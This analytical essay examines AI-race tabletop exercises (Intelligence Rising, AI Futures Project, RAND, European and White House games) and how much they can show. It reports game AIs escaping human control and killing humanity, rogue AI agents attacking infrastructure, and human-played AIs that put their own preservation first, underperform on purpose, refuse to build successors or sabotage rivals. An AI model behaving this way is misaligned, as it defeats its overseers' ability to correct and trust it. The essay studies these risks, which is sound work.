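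No team in any of the 43 games delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, even though in almost all of them the facilitator had explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to delay. Many players also came from backgrounds where people take AI risk seriously, and at least one team championed safety in almost every game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that games frequently went better when players paused before reaching AGI or comprehensive AI services. Pausing gave them time to check their systems' safety and often prevented a catastrophe. The two findings are compatible because they concern different moments. Before anyone can build the most advanced system, a team that pauses gives up some progress, and its rivals may agree to pause too. By the last turn, the team could win but suspects that a rival is close behind. If it waits alone, the rival may deploy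 first, steal the system or attack.

So the best time to arrange a pause seems to be well before anyone needs it, though the evidence for this has weaknesses. Teams that agreed to pause may already have trusted one another more than most, which could explain some of their better results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such cautious play "perhaps less realistic". And a team that refused to wait on the last turn knew the session was about to end, whereas a real government would have to face the consequences.

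### An online game in February 2021

Gruetzemacher ran an online game on 27 February 2021 in which most of these patterns appeared within a few hours. He and the players published accounts of it a few days later, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list a remote game on that date among the 43. Two people played the United States, and one person played each of China, Alphabet and Tencent. The players had met through a training programme for people who want to work on AI safety.

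The Chinese player was experienced and expected the others to be kind, cooperative people who wanted a happy ending. They decided to exploit this, partly for fun and partly to teach the others to be careful with ruthless partners. China started with 5 points of cyber power to America's 4, and could win by extending its lead to 3 points. From the first turn, it secretly put large resources into cyber power. In public, it expressed concern about the speed of AI development and asked Alphabet and the American government to share their technology.

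The Americans wanted an international body that would speed up safety research and stop work on more powerful AI. After six years of game time, all four teams had signed the Singapore Agreement, named for the voice channel where they negotiated it. The United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and all safety research would be public. A naval clash with China near Taiwan nearly ended the talks, but both sides backed down because the agreement required peace.

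The agreement had no arbiter and did not bind other companies, which were played by the facilitator and carried on with their research. Alphabet and Tencent used their soft power to try to persuade them to stop. An early draft had committed China to a ban on hacking and the loss of one point of cyber power. The Chinese player left this line out when posting a revised version, and the American player, who had to sign before the turn ended, did not notice.

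When China came close to winning through cyber power, the Americans privately agreed to ignore Alphabet's research on autonomous cyber weapons, which would break the agreement but keep China from winning. But Alphabet's player reasoned that if anyone was going to build transformative AI, it should be Alphabet, because it had the most talent and had done the most safety research. So Alphabet researched human-level decision-making, which opened the way to AGI.

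The player had wanted to do this in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked, so everyone saw it. The Americans had already used both their actions and could not think of a response in the two minutes they had left. One of them later realised they could have asked the facilitator whether the army could stop Alphabet.

China attacked Alphabet's headquarters in California with conventional forces, and used seven points of cyber power to damage its servers and block an American military response. Most of the world took China's side. Riots broke out in the United States, and a hardline president won the election. The American players were so ashamed of their part in the crisis that they tried to join China's coalition, but they lost the dice roll and Congress refused. They supported Alphabet's final attempt to build AGI, which failed because the company had only one unit of talent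 left. The new president retaliated with a nuclear strike larger than the Chinese attack.

China's cyber network was spread across many places and survived. China gained control, chose to build comprehensive AI services and spent years checking their safety before fully deploying them. They passed the safety roll, and China used them to establish worldwide communist rule while the United States was close to collapse.

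China won the race in this game, at least in the sense that it got safe AI and a lasting advantage. It had not been the leader in AI, and its route to winning included a nuclear attack. China's years of safety checks don't contradict the finding that no team delayed deployment, because it had no serious competitor by then and planned the checks before it had a finished system. The same player who had rushed to attack Alphabet could be patient once nobody else was in the race. One game can't prove that competition causes the haste, but this is what one would expect if it does.

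The American player who had agreed to look the other way concluded that a victory for another team would have been better than everyone losing. The player began to realise this during the game, but felt that acting on it would spoil the competition. The rules' lack of a joint victory therefore affected at least this player's decisions. The facilitator doubted that a real company would have announced its breach so openly, and thought he should have rolled dice to decide whether Alphabet could keep its work secret.

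### The Paris game

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes a game in Paris that ended with human extinction. Gruetzemacher facilitated it for 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. It was apparently not one of the 43, because he did not run the only French game on that list.

After an hour of play, the game had reached 2026 and the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher warned the players that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Research went well, and human-level AI came within reach by 2027. No team spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher told the players that if they managed to avoid a war, an AI catastrophe was now only a matter of time, but that they would have a chance if they found a way to work together.

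Each team distrusted the others and kept investing in more capable AI. In 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model began to improve itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control, and eventually killed everyone with a new form of nanotechnology.

The facilitator decided on the extinction, but the players chose the export ban, the lack of safety spending and the deployment. TIME reports that Gruetzemacher wanted the players to feel how quickly things could go wrong, and was not trying to predict the future. But his warnings during the game did not change what they did. Some of these players had worked in government, and the group hurried just as the students and AI safety enthusiasts had in many of the earlier games.

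## What other exercises found

The pattern in Intelligence Rising would be more convincing if games with other designers and rules also produced it. The AI Futures Project, RAND and the White House have all run exercises about advanced AI and the rivalry with China. These exercises support parts of the pattern, especially the finding that rivals try to cooperate too late, but their designs differ too much to confirm how a race would end. In the RAND exercises closest to the subject, nobody plays China. Jake Sullivan, who started the White House exercise as President Biden's national security adviser, won't disclose how it ended.

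### A person plays the AI

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit research organisation, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about very fast progress in AI that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI becomes better at AI research than the best human researchers, each generation of AI helps to build the next, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, only one of which is terrible for humanity, and the outcome depends on what the American and Chinese governments and a few other powerful groups decide. The project's tabletop exercise keeps the fast progress and lets players make the decisions.

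*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a session announcement from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes the format. The game starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. The AI codes as well as the company's best engineers and matches human experts in a growing range of other work. Participants play the American government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world and decides the results of contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain.

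Each turn takes about half an hour and represents one to three months. A session of three to four hours therefore has six to eight turns and covers between six months and two years, so a whole game can cover no more time than a single turn of Intelligence Rising. Some sessions run longer, and one player remembers a session of more than six hours.

The short timescale limits what players can do. They can't build a chip factory or wait several years for a friendlier president, and they would struggle to negotiate and ratify a treaty. They can still seize a company, steal a model or order a pause. The exercise is closer to a slow-motion version of Intelligence Rising's endgame than to the whole game. Its organisers also ask participants to act as their characters realistically would, whereas the designers of Intelligence Rising originally encouraged an occasional long shot.

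The two games also treat misalignment differently. In Intelligence Rising, the safety roll determines whether the AI is misaligned when it is deployed. In the AI Futures exercise, dice determine the AI's values at the start, and a participant then plays the AI accordingly. A misaligned AI can therefore bargain, hide its intentions or help one side against another before anyone discovers its values.

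Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in one of these games and wrote about it in June 2025. A dozen people took part, including players for the president, the president's chief of staff and the entire AI safety community. Adler's AI was not evil, but Adler was to put its preservation ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. The dice rolls went against the humans, and the AI became more capable in each round, including at training even more powerful AI systems.

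An AI with these values could behave well for most of a game. It would have little reason to harm people who kept it running, and would come into conflict with them only when someone tried to shut it down or replace it. But in a race, companies replace their systems every few months. A player in Adler's position might then want to slow the race down for selfish reasons, or to make sure the next system shared the current one's values.

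Something similar happened in another of the project's games. All the AIs were misaligned, yet they refused to begin a rapid cycle of self-improvement because they did not think they could control the resulting superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human). The AI players in that game were more cautious than the teams that reached the endgame of Intelligence Rising. Their restraint would be hard to rely on. If one AI refuses to build its successor, a rival's system may go ahead instead, which is the same problem a company faces when it stops to test.

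Players have described other games in which the AI's values surprised the humans. In one, the West's AI was aligned, but the other players did not know it. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was underperforming on purpose. This horrified the other Western players, who assumed it was misaligned. The AI's player explained after the game that the aim had been a smooth transition to a world with AGI. In another game, an American AI stopped helping to develop more powerful systems until people it trusted were in charge of the AI companies, but it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. One player thought this kind of result was unrealistic because the game had started with an optimistic mix of values for the AI.

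These stories are evidence that an AI with its own goals can change a race in ways that a single safety roll can't represent. They are little evidence of how often this happens, since players are more likely to retell a strange game than an ordinary one. The endings also depended on which government tried to stop the race. In two variants about a pause, humans won easily when Washington led the effort and lost easily when Beijing did.

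Having a person play the AI can skew the results. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably have better plans than Adler's, so the game may make a misaligned AI too easy to defeat. But a player with an instruction card may pursue one goal more consistently than a real system would. The designers also choose the range of values the dice can produce, so a high rate of AI takeovers would partly reflect their expectations.

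The games are also not independent of the scenario. The *AI 2027* team says it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people when writing it. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, says the exercise has had more than 200 participants, including experts and policymakers. Early games helped shape the scenario, which then set the pace of AI progress in games such as Adler's. If the early players were wrong about how fast AI would improve, later games would repeat their mistake.

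### Advising an American president

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are about how a government would respond to a crisis, and most of the events are scripted. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Between 10 and 16 people meet for two hours without preparing beforehand. In the sessions it reports, participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president on national security, and the facilitator chaired the meeting as the national security adviser.

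An expert briefs the group on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. The participants ask questions, discuss options that their staffs have supposedly prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn they get more news, which is usually bad, and repeat the process. They then look back at their first recommendation. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis. Participants assume that politics and technology are much as they are today unless the scenario specifies a change.

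RAND writes the crisis in advance, and no Chinese team can accept an offer or retaliate, so these exercises can't show that races tend to end in disaster. They are more useful for learning how American officials and analysts might reason in such a crisis. In some of RAND's sessions, former senior government officials played roles they knew from experience, whereas in Intelligence Rising a student might play the president for four hours.

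RAND keeps the exercise short so that it can repeat it with many kinds of people. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios over the series' first year or so, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, the sessions averaged about 13 people. On its page *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

Smith and colleagues argue that the potential effects of AGI are so large and uncertain that Washington will probably make policy mainly in response to crises rather than in advance. Governments in Intelligence Rising also reacted late, but RAND's work isn't further evidence of this pattern, because it assumes that governments will react to crises and studies how they could do it better.

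### Overtaking China or seeking an entente

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to a US–China race. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

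The participants first had to decide which claims to believe. China's deadline might be unrealistic, and an American company that wants public support has a reason to exaggerate its progress. If the government can't evaluate either claim, it may speed up in response to a Chinese breakthrough that isn't coming, or pay an American company for progress it hasn't made. Participants wanted the government to understand AI development at home and abroad well enough to judge such claims itself.

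Participants also debated what was holding American companies back. Many supported capital investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. The participants' concern about verifying technical claims could lead to a more careful response, but many of their practical suggestions would intensify the race by helping American companies go faster.

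Participants disagreed about China for two main reasons. First, they disagreed about whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to consider measures that could help American AI but make a US–China crisis more dangerous. They also favoured a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Second, they differed in how they weighed the danger of AI against the danger of falling behind. Those who worried less about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or countering China's. Those who emphasised safety were prepared to give up some of America's advantage for an entente, or understanding, with China.

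The invented numbers in the first section show how two advisers could read the same intelligence and disagree. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of coming first, a race is worth about 76 points to it when the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, but only 42 when the risk is 50 per cent. Development on agreed terms is worth 50. An adviser who puts the risk at 10 per cent should therefore recommend racing, and one who puts it at 50 per cent should recommend an agreement, even if they agree about China's intentions and about how bad it would be to come second.

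A belief in a decisive first-mover advantage also makes an agreement harder to arrange. It raises the stakes and convinces officials that they have only weeks to act. Bypassing the usual procedures would save time, but it would also deprive sceptical agencies of a chance to object. The belief doesn't rule out an agreement, however. Someone who fears that China will get AGI first has a good reason not to slow down alone, but might still accept a deal that slows both countries.

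The participants in Two Moonshots were more divided than the teams in Intelligence Rising, which nearly always ended up racing. This may be partly because participants in a two-hour meeting can recommend an entente without having to negotiate one, whereas players in Intelligence Rising have to offer terms to other players and may later learn that they cheated. The Chinese programme is also a premise of RAND's scenario, and CNAS describes China's actual approach to AGI as much less settled. The exercise is therefore evidence of how Americans might react to a Chinese race for AGI, but it doesn't show that one is under way.

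### The temptation to attack first

A government that believes in a lasting first-mover advantage may also consider a preventive attack to stop a rival from acquiring a dangerous capability. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, RAND found that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to cause explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think that these changes will be rapid and that whoever gets AGI first will keep the advantage. RAND's Breakwater game, from April 2026, is also about preventive attack.

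These are largely the same beliefs that made participants in Two Moonshots favour an aggressive response. The victory conditions of Intelligence Rising give every player similar beliefs, so it is not surprising that the runner-up attacked in quite a few of those games. Axios reports that the game's developers see this as a growing concern.

Import AI takes RAND's finding to mean that a country in the lead is more likely to attack. The leader could have a motive, especially if it expects its rival to catch up. But a leader that is close to finishing can finish without attacking, while the runner-up may believe that attacking is the only way to avoid permanent inferiority. Intelligence Rising gives more reason to worry about the runner-up, at least in the last turn.

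### When the attacker might be an AI

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, participants have to respond to an attack without knowing who is behind it. The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. The agents have spread through computer networks around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

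Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with small changes between runs. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The last group was made up entirely of officials, while the third had only one among its twelve members. When all four groups reached the same conclusion, it therefore had support from more than one profession. However, all the participants came from circles with an interest in AI or national security, and many came through RAND's contacts.

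In the first turn, every group argued about who had carried out the attack. The answer mattered because the US could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

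A simple calculation shows why participants put so much value on attribution. Let *q* be the probability that China is responsible, and suppose that the only alternative is a rogue AI. The costs are invented. If the Americans mobilise against China and the culprit is an AI, they lose 60 points, because they have alienated the partner they need. If they cooperate with China and China is the culprit, they lose 40. The right response costs nothing. The expected losses are then

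mobilise: 60 × (1 − *q*)

cooperate: 40 × *q*

With these numbers, they should mobilise only if they are more than 60 per cent sure that China did it. At exactly 60 per cent, their expected loss is 24 points whether or not they mobilise, and conclusive evidence would eliminate it. If they were already 95 per cent sure, the same evidence would reduce their expected loss by only 3 points.

Participants also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said uncertainty about this would push them towards a more aggressive response and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. This is dangerous because officials would feel the most pressure to act in the first hours of such a crisis, when they would know least about who was responsible.

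China would face a similar problem. If attacks occurred around the world, Beijing might have to decide whether Washington was behind them, and American mobilisation would look like evidence that it was. No one could explore this in the exercise because no one played China. A Chinese team might have denied responsibility, offered help, or made threats of its own.

Participants recommended some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But every group doubted that the government could shut down the right systems quickly. It would need help from the companies that make and operate them, some of which are outside the United States. Two groups also worried that requiring manufacturers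 to build shutdown switches into many products could harm security and civil rights.

Once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible, participants in all four groups said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted the two governments to set up a back channel in advance to become familiar with the danger and coordinate a response. One group noted that a rogue AI might already have compromised ordinary telecommunications. A hotline over the public network might therefore fail during the kind of crisis it was built for.

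This is the clearest support for cooperation with China in RAND's published exercises, though the cooperation is narrow. The two countries would be fighting a common enemy that was already attacking both, so neither would have to give up a lead. Participants still saw China as a rival, and asked for ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. In every group, some participants also wanted a plan for continuing AI research during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI.

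Participants disagreed about how far the public should get involved. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. All the participants wanted to fight back against the AI but were unsure how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

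Agreements may come late because the evidence that would persuade both governments to cooperate may not appear until the disaster has begun. In Two Moonshots, the danger from AI was still only predicted, and participants disagreed about whether to seek an understanding with China. In Robot Insurgency, the danger was already real, and all the groups wanted to cooperate. The scenarios differ in other ways too, so this explanation is only a hypothesis.

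### Too late to negotiate

European officials also found negotiation too slow in a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the officials' own government had funded and promoted, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

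The officials found it awkward to act against a company that their own state had backed, because doing so meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the economic cost. They also relied on the developer's own risk assessment because they had no reliable way to check it. Governments in Intelligence Rising had similar trouble with the companies they supported, but the European exercises suggest that a government that has invested its money and reputation in one AI company may be slow to restrain it even without a race with China.

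The officials wanted international arrangements they could activate quickly, because negotiating new ones during the crisis took too long. They also wanted to agree in advance on what would count as a national crisis, because they had spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

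The most consistent finding across these exercises is that negotiations start too late. In Intelligence Rising, rivals who began talks in the last turn usually failed to agree. The Americans in Robot Insurgency wanted a channel to Beijing before they needed it, and the Europeans wanted a framework that was ready to use. The designs encourage this finding, which makes the agreement between exercises weaker evidence. RAND asks participants which plans and capabilities they wish they had, and in an emergency people naturally name the ones nobody prepared. Its two-hour sessions also leave little time for diplomacy and include no foreign government to talk to. Still, the finding is plausible, since real negotiations between rivals rarely finish in a week.

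RAND also held ten exercises, with 119 participants, on a race for weapons that AI makes possible (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed by AI causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict the AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them, and when to threaten retaliation. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Like the defensive measures in Robot Insurgency, this would help even if no one knew who was responsible, and it would not depend on a rival keeping a promise.

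### The White House exercise

Sullivan told TIME that in 2022 he began a process to prepare the American government for the possible arrival of AGI. The officials, who met in the White House Situation Room, came from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, and played those moves against each other to see how the race might develop "under different circumstances".

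This could be the most relevant exercise, because the participants worked for the government that would have to make the decisions, and they apparently varied the conditions, as a test of agreements would require. But the details are classified, and Sullivan has not disclosed whether the officials considered an agreement, how often they repeated the exercise or how it ended.

Sullivan became more worried about catastrophic AI risk while in office, and said that the government has to take dramatic misalignment extremely seriously. This change can't be attributed to the exercise, because he had many other sources of information. He also did not conclude that the United States should stop competing. He told TIME in February 2025 that he saw no contradiction between safety and a vigorous effort to win, since the point of winning is to have AI that works for people.

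His successors took a different view. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until August 2025, told TIME that most people in the administration thought a self-reinforcing explosion in AI capabilities was unlikely. A new president brought a change of strategy, as in many games of Intelligence Rising. Whatever the officials in the Situation Room learned may have had little influence after January 2025.

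### The designs side by side

The accounts of these exercises don't describe Chinese officials or researchers making China's decisions. The White House exercise relied on American officials to anticipate Beijing's moves, and in RAND's two scenarios about the rivalry, China's moves are all scripted. The exercises are therefore much better evidence of how Americans and Europeans expect a race to go than of how China would behave in one.

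| Exercise | Players | Fixed in advance | Who decides for China | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | Usually 8 to 12 people as governments and companies | Fast AI progress, technology tree, victory conditions | A team, mostly of Western players | Races were the norm, and no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns |
| AI Futures Project, about 25 games for *AI 2027* and others since | About a dozen in Adler's game, including one as the AI | Pace of AI progress, starting situation, range of AI values | A participant | Endings varied with the AI's values and with who led a pause |
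| RAND's Two Moonshots, 6 runs | Advisers to the American president | China's AGI programme, an American company's claim to have AGI | Nobody | Participants split between outpacing China and seeking an entente |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency, 4 runs | 50 people as advisers to the American president | The cyberattack and its cause | Nobody | All groups wanted to cooperate with China against a rogue AI |
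| White House, from 2022 | American officials | Classified | American officials | Not disclosed |

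## How much such games can show

A tabletop exercise can show that a chain of events is possible, that a plan has a weak point, and how particular people reason under pressure, but not how likely an outcome is. In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns. This is good evidence that well-informed people can talk themselves into taking the risk, but poor evidence of how often a real company or government would.

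### Possibilities, weak points and probabilities

*Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) explains that researchers use wargames to study rare events and topics where evidence is hard to observe. A race to AGI fits both descriptions. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel, then head of wargaming at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge games produce "indicative", meaning that a game can at best point to possibilities and to some potential causes and effects. A game can never truly predict what will happen, because events also depend on thousands of accidents that no decision-maker controls.

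Games are most reliable when they expose a gap that anyone can then check. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than wait for it to arrive, which was also true outside the game. The Singapore Agreement in the February 2021 game had such a gap because it did not bind the other AI companies. Readers can see that a real treaty could have the same gap without trusting the dice or the facilitator.

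The players' reasoning can also be informative. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear escalation with wargames, argue that how and why players decide matters as much as what they decide, so they treat the debrief as an essential part of the analysis in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). In the February 2021 game, Alphabet's player broke the agreement partly because the company had done the most safety research. This shows that concern for safety can lead someone to break a safety agreement, but it doesn't show how many people would do so.

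A game that people play once shows "a" potential future, not the most likely one, according to Goldblum and Reddie (2023) in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*. To find out what causes an outcome, they recommend running many games in two versions that differ in a single feature and assigning players to them at random. They did something like this with SIGNAL, a nuclear wargame in which researchers can change the weapons each player starts with, and found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Such a result shows what difference one weapon makes among those players, but not how likely a nuclear war is.

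How the organisers adjudicate also limits what they can learn. Rubel distinguishes rigidly assessed games, which follow fixed rules and tables, from freely assessed ones, in which umpires decide what happens. If the rules of a rigid game represent reality well, analysts can work backwards from the result to look for reasons. A free game can still reveal flaws in a plan, but it can't show "who would win". Intelligence Rising mixes the two. Fixed odds govern research, so a facilitator can trace a company's lead to its talent and its luck. Treaties, nationalisations and attacks, which matter most to the case for an agreement, depend much more on the facilitator's judgement.

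Rubel suggests treating the record of a game as artificial history and asking which decisions and rulings produced each event. In the February 2021 game, the line that disappeared from the draft agreement could have been lost in any hurried negotiation. But Alphabet broke the agreement openly only because its player had misunderstood how secret actions worked. Rubel would call this a game artifact, a defect that corrupts cause and effect. China attacked California because of the public breach, so the war resulted partly from the player's misunderstanding of the rules.

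### Rules that contain the conclusion

Critics can object that the designers of these games wrote the result into the rules, and the designers of Intelligence Rising partly agree. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. They then report that governments usually fell behind. The rules also reward the first team to reach the top of the technology tree and make everyone's survival depend on a dice roll. If the critics are right, the results of the 43 games mostly reflect the rules.

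The endings are especially open to this objection. Rubel recalls a game at the Naval War College in which a small Red force beat a larger Blue fleet with five lucky rolls in a row, at odds of about 3 in 10,000. A student protested, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" In a game that ends with a safety roll, whether humanity survives also depends on luck and the odds the facilitator has set.

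A Cold War precedent shows how far results can vary with the people behind a game. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematics and social science divisions disagreed about what nuclear weapons meant for war and politics, and created the first political-military simulations to study the question. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of these "Cold War Games", reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists showed restraint. An official who saw only one division's games would have formed a very different idea of nuclear war from one who saw only the other's. RAND's scientists later laid the foundations of nuclear deterrence theory, but this doesn't show that the games changed any policy.

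The best reply is that the rules of Intelligence Rising tempt teams to deploy but don't force them to, and every team that was offered a delay refused it. Some of the game's assumptions have also held up well. The designers deliberately made AI progress fast, and by 2024 they found, to their chagrin, that this pace had been surprisingly accurate.

Exercises with other rules, such as RAND's, also found that rivals start cooperating too late, but this supports the defenders' case less than it seems to. Rubel imagines two games in which the enemy sinks several of the same type of ship. The organisers of one examined the ships' defences closely. The organisers of the other were studying how commanders handle reports and had little reason to get the sinkings right, so the two results can't be combined into a finding about the ship. Similarly, RAND's exercises produced a wish for earlier talks,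 which is a different result from a failed negotiation in Intelligence Rising.

An experiment could settle part of this dispute by testing whether teams rush because the rules don't allow a joint victory. Suppose the designers ran 40 games, fewer than they have already run, and assigned players at random to 20 with the present rules and 20 in which all teams could win together. If teams delayed deployment in six games, all under the joint-victory rules, the designers could say with some confidence that their original victory conditions had caused some of the haste. If the rules made no difference, all six would fall in that group only about 1 per cent of the time.

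### Designers who referee and write up their own game

The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising also helped to design the game and co-wrote the study of it. Their expectations could therefore have influenced every stage, including the design of the technology tree, rulings up to the last turn, and the choice of which memories to report. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation and regularly compared notes while running the games. Their agreement about what usually happened is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be.

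Goldblum and Reddie warn that designers who adjudicate can push a game towards an outcome its sponsor already wanted. This can also happen without bad intentions. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, a small group of experts working for the organisers played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they made quick, aggressive decisions, which let the Blue commanders strike first and win an overwhelming victory. The conclusion afterwards was that computer networks were valuable because they sped up command. Rubel thinks the unrealistic national leadership invalidated that conclusion.

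In defence of the study, the one author who had not facilitated any games organised the collection of evidence, and the facilitators answered separately before discussing their answers. The facilitators describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, yet they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, a change they would hardly have chosen in advance. They also had little financial reason to exaggerate, since they earned a fixed rate for paid sessions and ran roughly half of the games unpaid.

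How much the objection matters depends on the finding. It is easy to misremember whether the runner-up attacked in "quite a few" games or only in some, especially when facilitators filled in a form for only 17 of the 43 games. A team that stopped to do more safety work when it was about to win would be much harder to forget. But the facilitators also chose how to present the option of delay, and a few words about what a rival might be doing could have discouraged a team from taking it. Recordings, outside adjudicators and analysts who don't know the designers' expectations would help. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop and run such games so that they can compare the lessons.

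### Worried Western players

Groups found Intelligence Rising by word of mouth, and the players tended to be young, educated and affluent, and from Europe or North America. Many already took AI risk seriously. They poorly represent the people who would make the decisions in Washington, and represent those in Beijing even less well.

The bias towards players who worry about AI could have made delays either more or less common. The usual reply is that it strengthens the main finding, because if even these people won't delay, others presumably won't either. That would be convincing if players had been deciding for themselves, but they were playing characters. A player who thinks that technology executives are reckless may play one recklessly for the sake of realism, and more worried players may make their characters more reckless. People who know the literature on AI races may also expect a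 race to end badly and play accordingly.

The games can show less about China. Western players' expectations of Beijing matter because American officials would act on their own expectations in a real crisis, but they don't show whether Beijing would keep an agreement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think comparing their lessons with games in other parts of the world would be informative. The most useful comparison would be with games in which Chinese officials or researchers play China, ideally against Americans.

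### Boldness without consequences

Players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with lives at stake. In Cold War games, for example, American players often lost amphibious groups because they had left the ships in exposed positions. Rubel gives three reasons for this aggression: nobody really dies, no subordinate commander can protest a dangerous order, and players needn't plan for what happens after the game ends. Intelligence Rising seems to have all three problems. A team that deploys unsafe AI loses only a game, no safety engineer threatens to resign, and the players know the session will end soon.

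Serious players can be restrained even when nothing real is at stake. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of Cold War games in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war. The participants chose not to launch nuclear attacks. They wanted to avoid retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

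It is less clear how well this defends the AI games. Pauly's senior officials had spent their careers learning caution, while many players of Intelligence Rising were students. The choices also differed. The officials resisted a nuclear launch, which is destructive even if everything works, while the AI players gave in to the temptation to deploy advanced AI, which might bring enormous benefits and win the game.

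The designers could easily reduce the problem by not telling players which turn is the last. They could also continue the game for a turn or two after deployment, so that teams face the consequences. If teams then began to delay deployment, the game's approaching end would explain much of their earlier haste. If they still refused to delay, the objection would be much weaker.

### Zero delays in 43 games

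It is tempting to turn the absence of delays into a number. If each game has the same chance *p* of a delay, and the games are independent, the chance of seeing no delay in *n* games is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the highest value of *p* compatible with the result is the one that makes this expression equal to 0.05. When *n* is large, that value is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. For 43 games it is 3/43, or about 7 per cent. This might suggest that teams about to deploy the most advanced AI delay at most 7 per cent of the time.

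That conclusion would be wrong, first because the games are not independent. They share their rules, three facilitators and a network of players, so each new game partly repeats the previous ones. Survey researchers have a standard correction for this. If the games fall into groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how alike the games in a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then *n* games contain only as much information as

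*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose, to keep things simple, that each facilitator ran a third of the games alone, so that *m* is about 14. Nobody has measured *ρ*, but the upper limit depends heavily on it.

| Similarity of one facilitator's games (*ρ*) | Equivalent number of independent games | Highest rate of delay compatible with none observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 23% |
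| 0.5 | 6 | 41% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

Even this treats the three facilitators as independent of one another, which they were not.

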